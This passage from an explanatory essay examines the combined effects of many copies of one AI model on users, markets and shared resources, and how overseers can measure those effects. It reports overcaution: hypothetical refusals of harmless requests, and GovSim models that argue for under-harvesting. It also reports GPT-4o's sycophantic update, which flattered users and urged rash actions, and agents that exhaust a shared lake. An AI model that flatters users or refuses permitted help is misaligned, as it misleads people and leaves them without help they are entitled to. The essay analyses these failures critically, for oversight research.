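Some of the narrowing is easy to reverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to choose an idea that other models writing metaphors would not, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports a technique that raised measured diversity by 85–167%, though only 16 people tried it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that writers also work harder to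 be different when they are rewarded for it. Doshi and Hauser paid nothing extra for originality, whereas a novelist cannot sell a publisher the same plot as everyone else. But in Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI ideas generally improved individual writers' ratings, which gave the writers a reason to accept them.

An honest instance could tell a writer that the river is the obvious metaphor for time, because that is general knowledge, but it would not know that another instance had just suggested it to the writer's neighbour.

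### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A lean can also appear suddenly, when a company updates its model and every new conversation gets the changed version. This happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

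OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. One thumbs-up for a flattering reply does no harm, but a model rewarded for millions of such replies learns to flatter everybody.

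The new version did well in OpenAI's ordinary tests. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model that had become better at pleasing them. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

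By Sunday, a weekend of usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company has not published an estimate of how many of them acted on bad advice during those days.

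An honest instance of the new version could have admitted praising a rash plan if it recognised the plan as rash. It could not have reported that it praised such plans more often than the old version did, because it had no access to the old version's answers. A tester could have found this difference before release by giving both versions the same rash plans.

### Signs of crisis in a small share of users

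Some facts about users are visible only by counting across many conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. At 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

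An instance may see the signs in its own user's messages and can report them. But the total of 1.2 million is spread across many instances, so an overseer needs to analyse usage in bulk to find it.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good test can flag more healthy people than real cases. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a test detects every case but also wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among a million users, it would flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 healthy people, so a simple count would give about 11 times the true rate. OpenAI mentions this problem in a footnote but gives no error range for its shares. Missed cases would lower the estimates.

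The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. People already in distress may turn to it for help, and OpenAI offers no comparison with similar people who don't use it. As with the rash resignations, the cause can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

With this many users, even a low rate of bad answers affects many people. If, for illustration, the model responded badly to one in 100 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimates that an update made responses that fall short of its standards 65–80% less common, depending on the kind of conversation. Those standards involve some judgment, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

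### Personal context and accurate sources

Copies of a model give different people different answers because people tell them different things. A chatbot that knows each user's job, health and family will not give everyone the same career advice. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers chose to work with the AI in a language other than English. Their metaphors were somewhat more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the main findings.

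Personal context can also hide a tendency that instances share. If a flattering model agrees with both supporters and opponents of a policy, both sides become more certain but the effects on average opinion cancel out, so an overseer who tracked only the average would not notice. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

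Small influences towards the truth add up over many users just as reliably as harmful ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, because it gives them so much information. They cite studies in which chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and increased their political knowledge as much as internet searches did, but also one in which chatbots convinced people of conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

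How much a shared source helps also depends on what people do with the answer. Suppose each of 100 people in a town has a 70% chance of knowing the right answer to a question, and a chatbot has a 90% chance. If each person has to decide whether to take a medicine, they will be right more often if they all follow the chatbot. If they have to vote on where to dig a well, the majority would almost always be right without the chatbot, but would be wrong one time in ten if everyone followed it. The vote works that well only if the townspeople make their mistakes independently, which neighbours who read the same newspaper probably don't.

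## Asking an instance about the effect of all its copies

An instance that suggests a river to a writer as a metaphor for time cannot see its copies making the same suggestion in other conversations, but it can work out what would happen if they all did. An overseer can therefore ask about an action in two ways. The *single-action question* is "what does my action cause?", and the *all-copies question* is "what happens if every copy in my position does this?"

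Suppose that 200 homes share a transformer with 400 kilowatts to spare at night, and in each home an instance of the same model decides when to charge the car. Each car draws 7 kilowatts, so 57 can charge at once. The cheapest hour changes every night, and every instance picks it. An instance asked about its own action can truthfully answer that it will add 7 kilowatts, less than 2% of the spare capacity. If asked about the effect of all the copies, it should answer that they will add 1,400 kilowatts and cause a power cut. The second answer is the better forecast because all the copies respond to the same prices in the same way.

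### How much one choice reveals about the others

An instance that charges a car at 1 a.m. does not make any other car charge then. Its choice is only evidence of what the copies are choosing, and the strength of that evidence depends on the correlation between them. If each copy takes an action with probability $p$, and any two copies' choices have correlation $\rho$, then an instance that takes the action should expect each other copy to take it with probability

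$$\Pr(\text{another copy acts}\mid\text{this one acts})=p+\rho\,(1-p)$$

Suppose each of eight night hours is equally likely to be the cheapest, so $p$ is one in eight. If the copies ignored the prices and picked hours at random, the correlation would be 0, and an instance charging at 1 a.m. should expect about 25 other cars and a load of 181 kilowatts. At a correlation of 0.1, it should expect 42 other cars and 303 kilowatts. At 0.5, it should expect 112 other cars and 791 kilowatts. The expected load passes the limit at a correlation of about 0.18.

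Asking about a single action assumes that the correlation between copies is 0, and asking about all copies assumes that it is 1. The real correlation is somewhere in between, but on this street, asking about all copies gives a more useful warning even when they are only weakly correlated.

A sceptical instance could reply that its choice won't affect when the other cars charge, so it may as well take the cheapest hour. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply is sound. It is unsound under *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, an agent following the theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. For copies of one model, this is almost the all-copies question. The people who train the model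 don't need to settle the dispute, because changing the weights changes what every copy does.

### A bar with sixty seats

An instance scheduling an electric car's charging still has to pick an hour, even if it predicts that every copy choosing the cheapest one will cause a power cut. If every copy moves to the second-cheapest hour, the cars will all charge at once again.

Economists know this difficulty as the El Farol bar problem, after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the version in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Going is better than staying home if at most 60 people go, and worse if more do. Suppose all 100 customers follow advice from copies of one model, and the copies have identical information. If the model follows a fixed rule, all the customers make the same choice, so the bar is always either empty or overcrowded.

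The copies can do better by choosing at random. If each sends its customer with probability 0.6, then 60 people come on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100\times 0.6\times 0.4}\approx 4.9$$

Attendance is then usually between 55 and 65, but it is above 60 on 46% of nights. A lower probability leaves some seats empty and avoids most of the crowding. To compare the policies, let an evening in an uncrowded bar be worth 1, an evening in a crowded bar −1, and an evening at home 0:

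| What the copies do | Average attendance | Nights with more than 60 people | Average value per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 100 | 100% | −1 |
| Send no one | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Send each customer with probability 0.6 | 60 | 46% | 0.01 |
| Send each customer with probability 0.5 | 50 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Send 60 customers from a list | 60 | 0% | 0.60 |

If the copies attend with a probability that fills the bar on average, they gain almost nothing, because the losses on crowded nights offset the gains on good ones. At these values, copies with identical information do best when each attends with a probability of about 0.5.

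That policy fails if the instances go back to the single-action question. When 99 customers each go with probability 0.5, the hundredth has a 98% chance of getting a seat, so an instance that considers only its own customer should always send her. If every copy reasons this way, all 100 customers go.

According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the bar problem essentially has no *pure-strategy equilibrium*, meaning a set of fixed choices that nobody would want to change. This is true only if all the customers have to follow the same rule. If 60 of the 100 customers go and the other 40 stay home, nobody gains by switching, because a sixty-first arrival would make the bar crowded. Copies cannot reach this arrangement by reasoning alone, since any argument for sending one customer applies equally to all 100. They need information that differs between them. If someone gave each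 customer a membership number from 00 to 99, the copies could send those with numbers below 60 this week and shift the range next week.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Takata and colleagues had 20 language model agents play the game while moving around a simulated space, where they could message one another. According to a later study of the same problem, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the agents became keen to go to the bar without being told to, formed social groups, and settled into a pattern in which attendance fluctuated slightly above capacity. Takata and colleagues concluded that the agents had not fully solved the problem and had behaved more like people.

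Attendance that stays just above capacity is a poor result, because a bar with 63 people is crowded for all 63. As the later study points out, Takata and colleagues did not systematically compare the agents with analytical baselines or measure how often and how badly the bar overfilled, so it is unclear whether the agents did better than they would have by tossing coins. The agents could also talk to one another, which instances in separate chats cannot.

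### A lake that five copies fish

For some shared resources, one fixed rule works for everybody, and asking an instance about the effect of all its copies can lead it directly to that rule. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of such resources. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, unless the stock has fallen below 5 tons, in which case it does not recover. Two other versions use pasture and clean river water instead of fish. The five agents are separate instances of one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains.

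If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can repeat this every month and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends with 20. A single agent that overfishes also ends up with less. If it takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain and the lake refills to 80. The sustainable catch is then 8 tons each, so the agent gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 22 over the remaining eleven.

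Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version, for up to 12 months:

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (120 is the sustainable maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
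| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Four of the eight models in the last row had an average gain of exactly 20, which is what agents get by using up the whole resource in the first month.

The researchers then borrowed an idea from moral psychology called *universalization*, in which people judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink the next month. With this sentence added, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent gained an average of 29 more units, about 24% of the maximum of 120. These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again.

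This is good evidence that agents act on the total once they have it, but much weaker evidence that they can work it out, because the added sentence gave them the sustainable amount for that month. The agents also had every fact needed to calculate it, including the number of agents, the size of the stock and how fast it grows. An instance that recommends a cove has none of the equivalent figures.

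In separate tests, Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without group discussion, and even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable amount also made the resource last longer. This fits the researchers' explanation that the weaker models failed because they could not foresee the combined effect of their choices. But stronger models are better at most things, so the link could have other causes. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones could probably do the arithmetic easily.

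Communication also helped, since the four models that had done best overused the resource by 22% more without it. In most of the conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites several later studies of how elected leaders, sanctions and reputation affect cooperation among language models. These remedies require agents to know something about what the others have done, so they are more like community governance than like improving the question put to a single instance.

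### Predicting what the copies will do

An instance asked in an ordinary conversation about the effect of all its copies has to predict what those copies would do. It has an advantage because it runs on the same weights. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether models can use this advantage. They trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A made-up example would be predicting whether their answer to some question would be an even number.

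They concluded that models can learn facts about themselves that they did not simply pick up by imitating their training data. They suggest that the model simulates its answer and then works out the answer's property. Their results on calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies) hint that it may even simulate the whole range of answers it could give. An instance would need to do this for the all-copies question, because it must estimate what share of its copies would name the same cove, not just which cove it would name itself.

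However, models showed this ability only on simple tasks and did not beat the baselines when the answer was longer. Models trained to predict themselves did no better on related tasks outside their training. The evidence for GPT-3.5 was weak. Much of the influence that adds up over many users comes in long answers, such as a page of career advice, rather than short ones, such as a cove recommendation.

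Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants to know what a model does in a situation can run it in that situation. An overseer therefore has little need for the model's own forecast, but an instance does need it, because it usually has to answer its user without first running many copies of itself.

### Acting with a stated probability

At the bar, each instance needs a good forecast and must also send its customer with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. If the copies aim for 50% but send their customers 60% of the time, the table gives crowding on 46% of nights instead of 2%.

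Language models can't reliably choose at random on their own, as the repeated passwords showed. A model may also settle on its answer while reasoning, so that randomly sampling the final words makes little difference.

The easy remedy is to let the instance call a random-number program and go to the bar if the number is below 0.5. But the instance has to recognise that it needs the program, which Anthropic's coding agent did not always do when asked for a password. The draws must also differ between copies. If the program starts from today's date, as simple ones sometimes do, every copy gets the same number and all 100 customers make the same choice.

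### What Anthropic tells its models

Developers can teach models to ask about the effect of all their copies. On 22 January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". For example, 1,000 people might ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should tell them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse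 the answer.

This exercise resembles the all-copies question but solves a different problem. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each of 999 curious people, and one malicious sender uses it to do 500 units of harm. The total is 499 units in favour of answering. An instance that considered a single sender, with a one in 1,000 chance of malice, would get 0.499 units in favour and reach the same decision. Imagining the crowd helps Claude estimate how likely misuse is, but the total is still the sum of the individual effects, because one person's use of the answer doesn't change the effect of another's. At the bar, each customer's evening depends on how many others come, so thinking about a typical sender gives the wrong answer.

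Anthropic suggests that thinking in policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This works best when one instance sees several of the parts. If a hacking group sends each part to a separate instance, one instance might see only a request for help reading a log file. Most of the 1,000 imagined people sending that request are ordinary programmers, so the right policy is to help.

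Other passages come closer to describing effects that copies produce together. Anthropic warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it wants Claude to avoid making people's views more alike. It also warns that errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations", which is one of its reasons for wanting Claude to prefer conventional behaviour, and to raise concerns or decline a task before doing anything more drastic. Its example is an agent that finds evidence of a massive fraud. If copies checked the accounts of a million honest companies, wrongly saw fraud in one out of 1,000, and called the police each time, about 1,000 innocent companies would face an investigation, even though each copy had what looked like good evidence.

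In these passages, Anthropic asks the model to remember that it acts at scale, but gives it no method for choosing when copies with the same information should act differently. A model could therefore take the advice about errors seriously and still send all 100 customers to the bar. Mowshowitz notes that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory.

There is some evidence that written guidance changes models' behaviour. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it were much less likely to break them than older models. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the constitution may not explain all of the improvement. It is also easier to check whether a model follows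 a rule about honesty than whether it reasons well about its copies, because that reasoning may leave no trace in any one answer.

### The missing numbers

Even an instance that asks the all-copies question every time lacks some of the facts it needs, such as how many copies there are. In a town with 100 customers, the copies were right to send each customer to the bar with probability 0.5. If the town has 130, the same policy brings 65 people on average and overcrowds the bar on nearly four nights in five.

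It is also unclear which copies are in "my position". Thousands of people may want a quiet beach on the same Friday, but one asks for a place to picnic, one asks in Dutch, and one mentions a dog. An instance that considers only copies given exactly the same words may be considering only itself and will see no danger, while one that considers every copy of the model will predict an absurdly large crowd. The relevant copies are those that would name the same cove, and an instance can identify them only as well as it can predict its own answers.

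Other companies' models may not follow the same policy. Suppose that 40 of the 100 customers use a rival's model, which always tells them to go to the bar. If the remaining 60 each go with probability 0.5, average attendance is 70 and the bar is overcrowded on more than 99% of nights. The copies' restraint only leaves more room for the rival's customers. In a small test of this in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell from 66 to 35. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could do so because they saw how much it took.

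The world also reacts to what the copies do. If 200 cars keep charging in the cheapest hour, the electricity company may raise the price of that hour, and the copies will all move to another one. GovSim avoided this problem by telling its agents exactly how fast the fish grow back.

An honest instance can often report a conditional fact. On the street with 200 homes, an instance that knew the transformer's capacity could say that the power will fail if more than 57 cars charge in the same hour, but somebody who can see the whole street has to count the cars that are charging. The sentence that helped the GovSim agents was also a conditional.

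### Refusing because of an imagined crowd

An instance can also be too cautious if it overestimates how many people its copies are advising. Suppose somebody asks for a good restaurant and the instance knows an excellent one with eight tables. It might withhold the name because the restaurant couldn't serve all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But if only five people ask for a restaurant in that town that evening, withholding the name protects nobody. The five users get worse advice and the restaurant loses their business.

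Copies of a model are as similar in their refusals as in their recommendations. An instance that refuses a reasonable request because of what might happen if every copy granted it should therefore also consider the effect of every copy refusing, which may leave a very large number of people without help. Anthropic similarly writes in its constitution that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and it lists refusals based on "possible but highly unlikely harms" among the mistakes it wants Claude to avoid.

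The same caution appeared in GovSim. Some models, GPT-4-turbo among them, tended to argue for catching less than the lake could sustain. If five agents each take 8 tons a month, the 60 tons left in the lake grow back to 100, the most it can hold. If they each take 10, the 50 tons left double to 100 as well, so the agents who take 8 forgo 120 tons of fish over a year.

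## Measuring the population from outside

An AI instance might not recommend a good restaurant because it fears that other instances will recommend it too and cause a crowd. The instance has to guess how many people are asking, but the company running the model usually has records of the conversations and could count how many people asked about dinner in that town that evening.

But records show only what happened, so an overseer needs an experiment or a simulation to find out whether people would have been better off without the advice.

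### How Clio reads a million conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio uses AI models to read and analyse conversations in bulk. People cannot do this by hand, because users send millions of messages a day and many contain private information (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a model answer fixed questions about each one, such as what the user wants. In a public dataset, for example, someone asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses, which Clio summarised as a request for a social media caption. It then embeds the summaries and groups similar ones into clusters, possibly thousands of them. Another model reads some summaries from each cluster and writes a title, in this case "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Finally, Clio sorts the clusters into broader groups, so an analyst can start with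 digital marketing and work down to captions.

Clio protects privacy at four points. The model that writes the summaries leaves out private details, as does the model that writes the titles. Clio also drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model removes clusters that still contain private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final output.

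Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, analysing a billion conversations would cost about half a million dollars.

Researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about troubling subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers suspect that Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects lowered the score and made the test conversations worse. When staff checked 200 real conversations, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

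Clio has found at least one pattern that no single conversation showed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and an honest instance could have reported only that it had written some keywords. Because of the pattern, staff investigated the accounts, then found and removed a network of automated accounts producing spam.

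For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster to its accounts. In another case, several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. A minimum number of accounts might have hidden that pattern, and nobody could have investigated it without a link to the accounts.

The spam accounts were easy to group because they all made the same request. The beach case would be harder to detect, because Clio would probably put a hundred thousand requests for a quiet cove into a harmless-looking cluster about travel tips. An analyst would have to think to ask, before Saturday, which place Claude had recommended. Even then, Clio might remove the answer, because it treats as private anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

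### Outside researchers and their questions

Tamkin and colleagues thought it difficult to give a formal privacy guarantee for written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) produces similar summaries with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be nearly the same if any single record were missing. The guarantee limits what an overseer can find, because a pattern shared by only a few conversations must largely disappear from the output.

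The need for stronger protection is debated. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack one set of results for two weeks. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will also hide more small patterns.

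The results they attacked came from a trial in which Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the trial. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), sorts the conversations by 17 features, including how much a mistake would matter and who directs the work. The group found that people delegated work with serious consequences in more than half of the conversations. The other two groups studied users' feelings and the time that Claude saves programmers. None of the three set out to measure how alike Claude's answers were.

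A badly worded question can distort the results, and the researchers may not notice because they cannot read the conversations. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", the model finds something wrong every time. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the cluster titles also exaggerate, so that agreeing with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

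According to the appendix, Clio's accuracy figures apply only to the topics of conversations. The 2024 study did not validate judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which an overseer would need to detect a sudden increase in flattery like the one in GPT-4o. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different clusters, so a cluster that seems to grow from one month to the next may not have grown. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, much as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of crisis.

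A second source of data can reveal mistakes in the sorting. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic compared a model's labels for work sessions with automatic records of what the software did. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the records. No such record exists for flattery or a slight political lean.

### A town with 300 jobs

Even perfect records of a job-search assistant's conversations would not show whether it created any jobs. Researchers usually measure an effect by giving the assistant to half the users, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. This works only if one person's treatment does not change another's outcome. Statisticians call such a change *interference*.

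Suppose a town has 1,000 people looking for work and 300 vacancies. Without the assistant, each person has a 30% chance of finding a job. The assistant makes its users' applications twice as effective, so each user is twice as likely to be hired as each non-user. The number of vacancies stays the same:

| Share of job seekers with the assistant | Users who find work | Non-users who find work | Everyone who finds work |
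|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 48% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 75% | 34% | 17% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | – | 30% |

If a company tests the assistant on half the town, it will find that 40% of users get jobs, compared with 20% of non-users. Half of that gap comes from users getting more jobs and the other half from non-users getting fewer, so nobody gains if the company then gives the assistant to everybody. The company would be wrong to conclude that the assistant adds 20 percentage points to people's chances of getting a job.

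Let $\bar Y_1(s)$ be the share of users who find work when a share $s$ of the town has the assistant, and $\bar Y_0(s)$ the share of non-users who do. The ordinary test measures

$$\bar Y_1(s)-\bar Y_0(s)=\underbrace{\left[\bar Y_1(s)-\bar Y_0(0)\right]}_{\text{gain to users}}-\underbrace{\left[\bar Y_0(s)-\bar Y_0(0)\right]}_{\text{change for non-users}}$$

With half the town using the assistant, this is 10 − (−10) = 20. The test cannot separate the two parts because it includes no town without the assistant, so it does not measure $\bar Y_0(0)$.

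If an honest instance knew how many other people were using the assistant, it could tell its user that the assistant raises their chance of getting a job from 30% to 40%. It could not say who would lose a job as a result. Those people would not know either, since a rejected applicant cannot tell whether she would have been hired in a town without the assistant.

### Varying how many people get help

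Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured both parts in an experiment with human job advisers, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The French government was paying private agencies up to €2,100 per person to help young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Each graduate who joined got a dedicated caseworker and was meant to meet them at least weekly.

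The researchers assigned people to the programme in two stages. They sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar ones, and within each group randomly assigned the markets to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates. They then chose at random which graduates in each market would get the offer. About a third of those offered help took it.

Eight months later, graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who had not. An ordinary test would have measured only this difference. But the graduates without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no programme. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that an offer made graduates only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if the programme had not existed. The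 gains later faded, and Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

The evidence of displacement is weaker than the headline suggests. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level. One would expect the loss to grow with the share of graduates who received help, but it did not clearly do so. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect such a pattern. The losses were larger where graduates competed mainly with one another and where jobs were scarce.

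Both patterns fit the theory of Crépon and colleagues. In the invented town, the number of vacancies is fixed. If employers instead created a job for every extra good applicant, as in some standard models, nobody would lose. Crépon and colleagues make an intermediate assumption, that firms hire more people when good applicants are easier to find, but each extra worker is worth less to the firm. Helping some job seekers then partly displaces others, especially when few firms are hiring.

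The two-stage design is expensive because it needs many separate markets. People in one town share its economy, so each additional person there adds less information. If outcomes within a town have a correlation of just 0.02, then by the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, 1,000 people there provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

### AI tests that assign people one at a time

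Companies and researchers have run large randomised tests of AI, but mostly by assigning individuals. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a test of an AI assistant with 5,940 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company assigned the assistant by worker for four weeks, then gave it to all its agents the next day, which ended the comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a test with 34,340 draft papers, in which researchers chose some papers at random and sent their authors AI feedback. Papers in the same field compete for places in the same journals, so part of any increase in publication could come from displacing authors who got no feedback.

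Some studies recognise the problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers seven uses of AI by an online retailer, notes that if AI changes what some customers buy, it may change the search results that other customers see. Interference can also make a tool look worse than it is. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics who write with AI and academics who do not, but the second group may learn from co-authors in the first, which would narrow the measured difference. The study therefore repeats the comparison without academics who had such co-authors. This was possible because published papers list their authors. There is no similar record of which job seekers lost places to which others.

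No company or research group appears to have published a test that randomly varied how many people in each market got an AI product, though one may exist. One difficulty is finding separate markets. Local job markets in France are reasonably separate, since only 17% of the eligible graduates who found work in a given quarter had to move for it. But the freelancers whose cover letters stopped being a useful signal to employers all worked on one worldwide website. Researchers there would have to separate markets by kind of job instead of by town, and a coder can apply for more than one kind.

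Measuring the results is also difficult. The French employment agency's records did not reliably show whether someone who left the register had found a job or given up looking, so the researchers surveyed thousands of people. An AI company knows even less about what happens to its users after a conversation, and nothing about people who never use its product.

### The same cases for every model

An overseer can measure how alike a product's instances are before the product affects a whole market. In a *correlation audit*, the overseer gives many models or instances the same cases and measures how much their errors overlap. Irregular's 50 requests for a password were a small correlation audit.

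For numerical decisions, an auditor can copy the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, who took the part of each model's trades that the facts did not explain and correlated it across models. They fitted each model's response to the facts on one set of scenarios and measured the unexplained part on another, so the fit could not remove some of what they wanted to measure.

An audit of yes-or-no decisions can be even simpler. Suppose an auditor writes up 100 loan applicants who are all equally creditworthy and has 50 separate instances decide on each. Let $p_c$ be the share of instances that reject applicant $c$, and $\bar p$ its average over all applicants. The correlation between two instances is then

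$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If the instances reject every applicant half the time, the variance in rejection rates across applicants is 0, and so is the correlation. If they always reject the same half of the applicants and always accept the rest, the correlation is 1. If they reject half of the applicants 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, the variance is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. At that correlation, even a very large number of instances amounts to only about six independent decision-makers. With 50 answers per applicant, chance adds about 0.02 to the estimated correlation, which the auditor can subtract.

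The applicants must be equally creditworthy because instances that judge well should agree on which applicants are good and which are bad. Kim and colleagues handled this expected agreement differently, by counting only questions that both models got wrong.

An auditor who gives every instance identical wording will probably overestimate the correlation, since real users phrase things differently. Testing only calm, ordinary cases may lead to an underestimate, if Qiu and Han are right that trading systems converge under stress. The audit also needs to include whatever the instances read, because eight false comments made the traders in the simulated market act alike, which an audit without comments would have missed.

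Academics and security companies have run the published audits, because anyone who can pay for access to the models can run one. For copies of a single model, the company that makes it is best placed to run the audit, because it has samples of real requests and can compare a new version with the old one before release. But an audit of the model alone misses what other companies build around it. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most evaluations test either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside.

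They describe an employer's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a service run by another company classifies him as in crisis. The chatbot responds as if he were, and the employer ends up with a formal report. Suppose a hundred employers had chosen different language models for their chatbots but used the same crisis detector. An audit of the language models would find little correlation, yet the hundred chatbots would escalate the same kinds of message. Similarly, the simulated wealth advisers' shared risk rules mattered more than which company's model they used.

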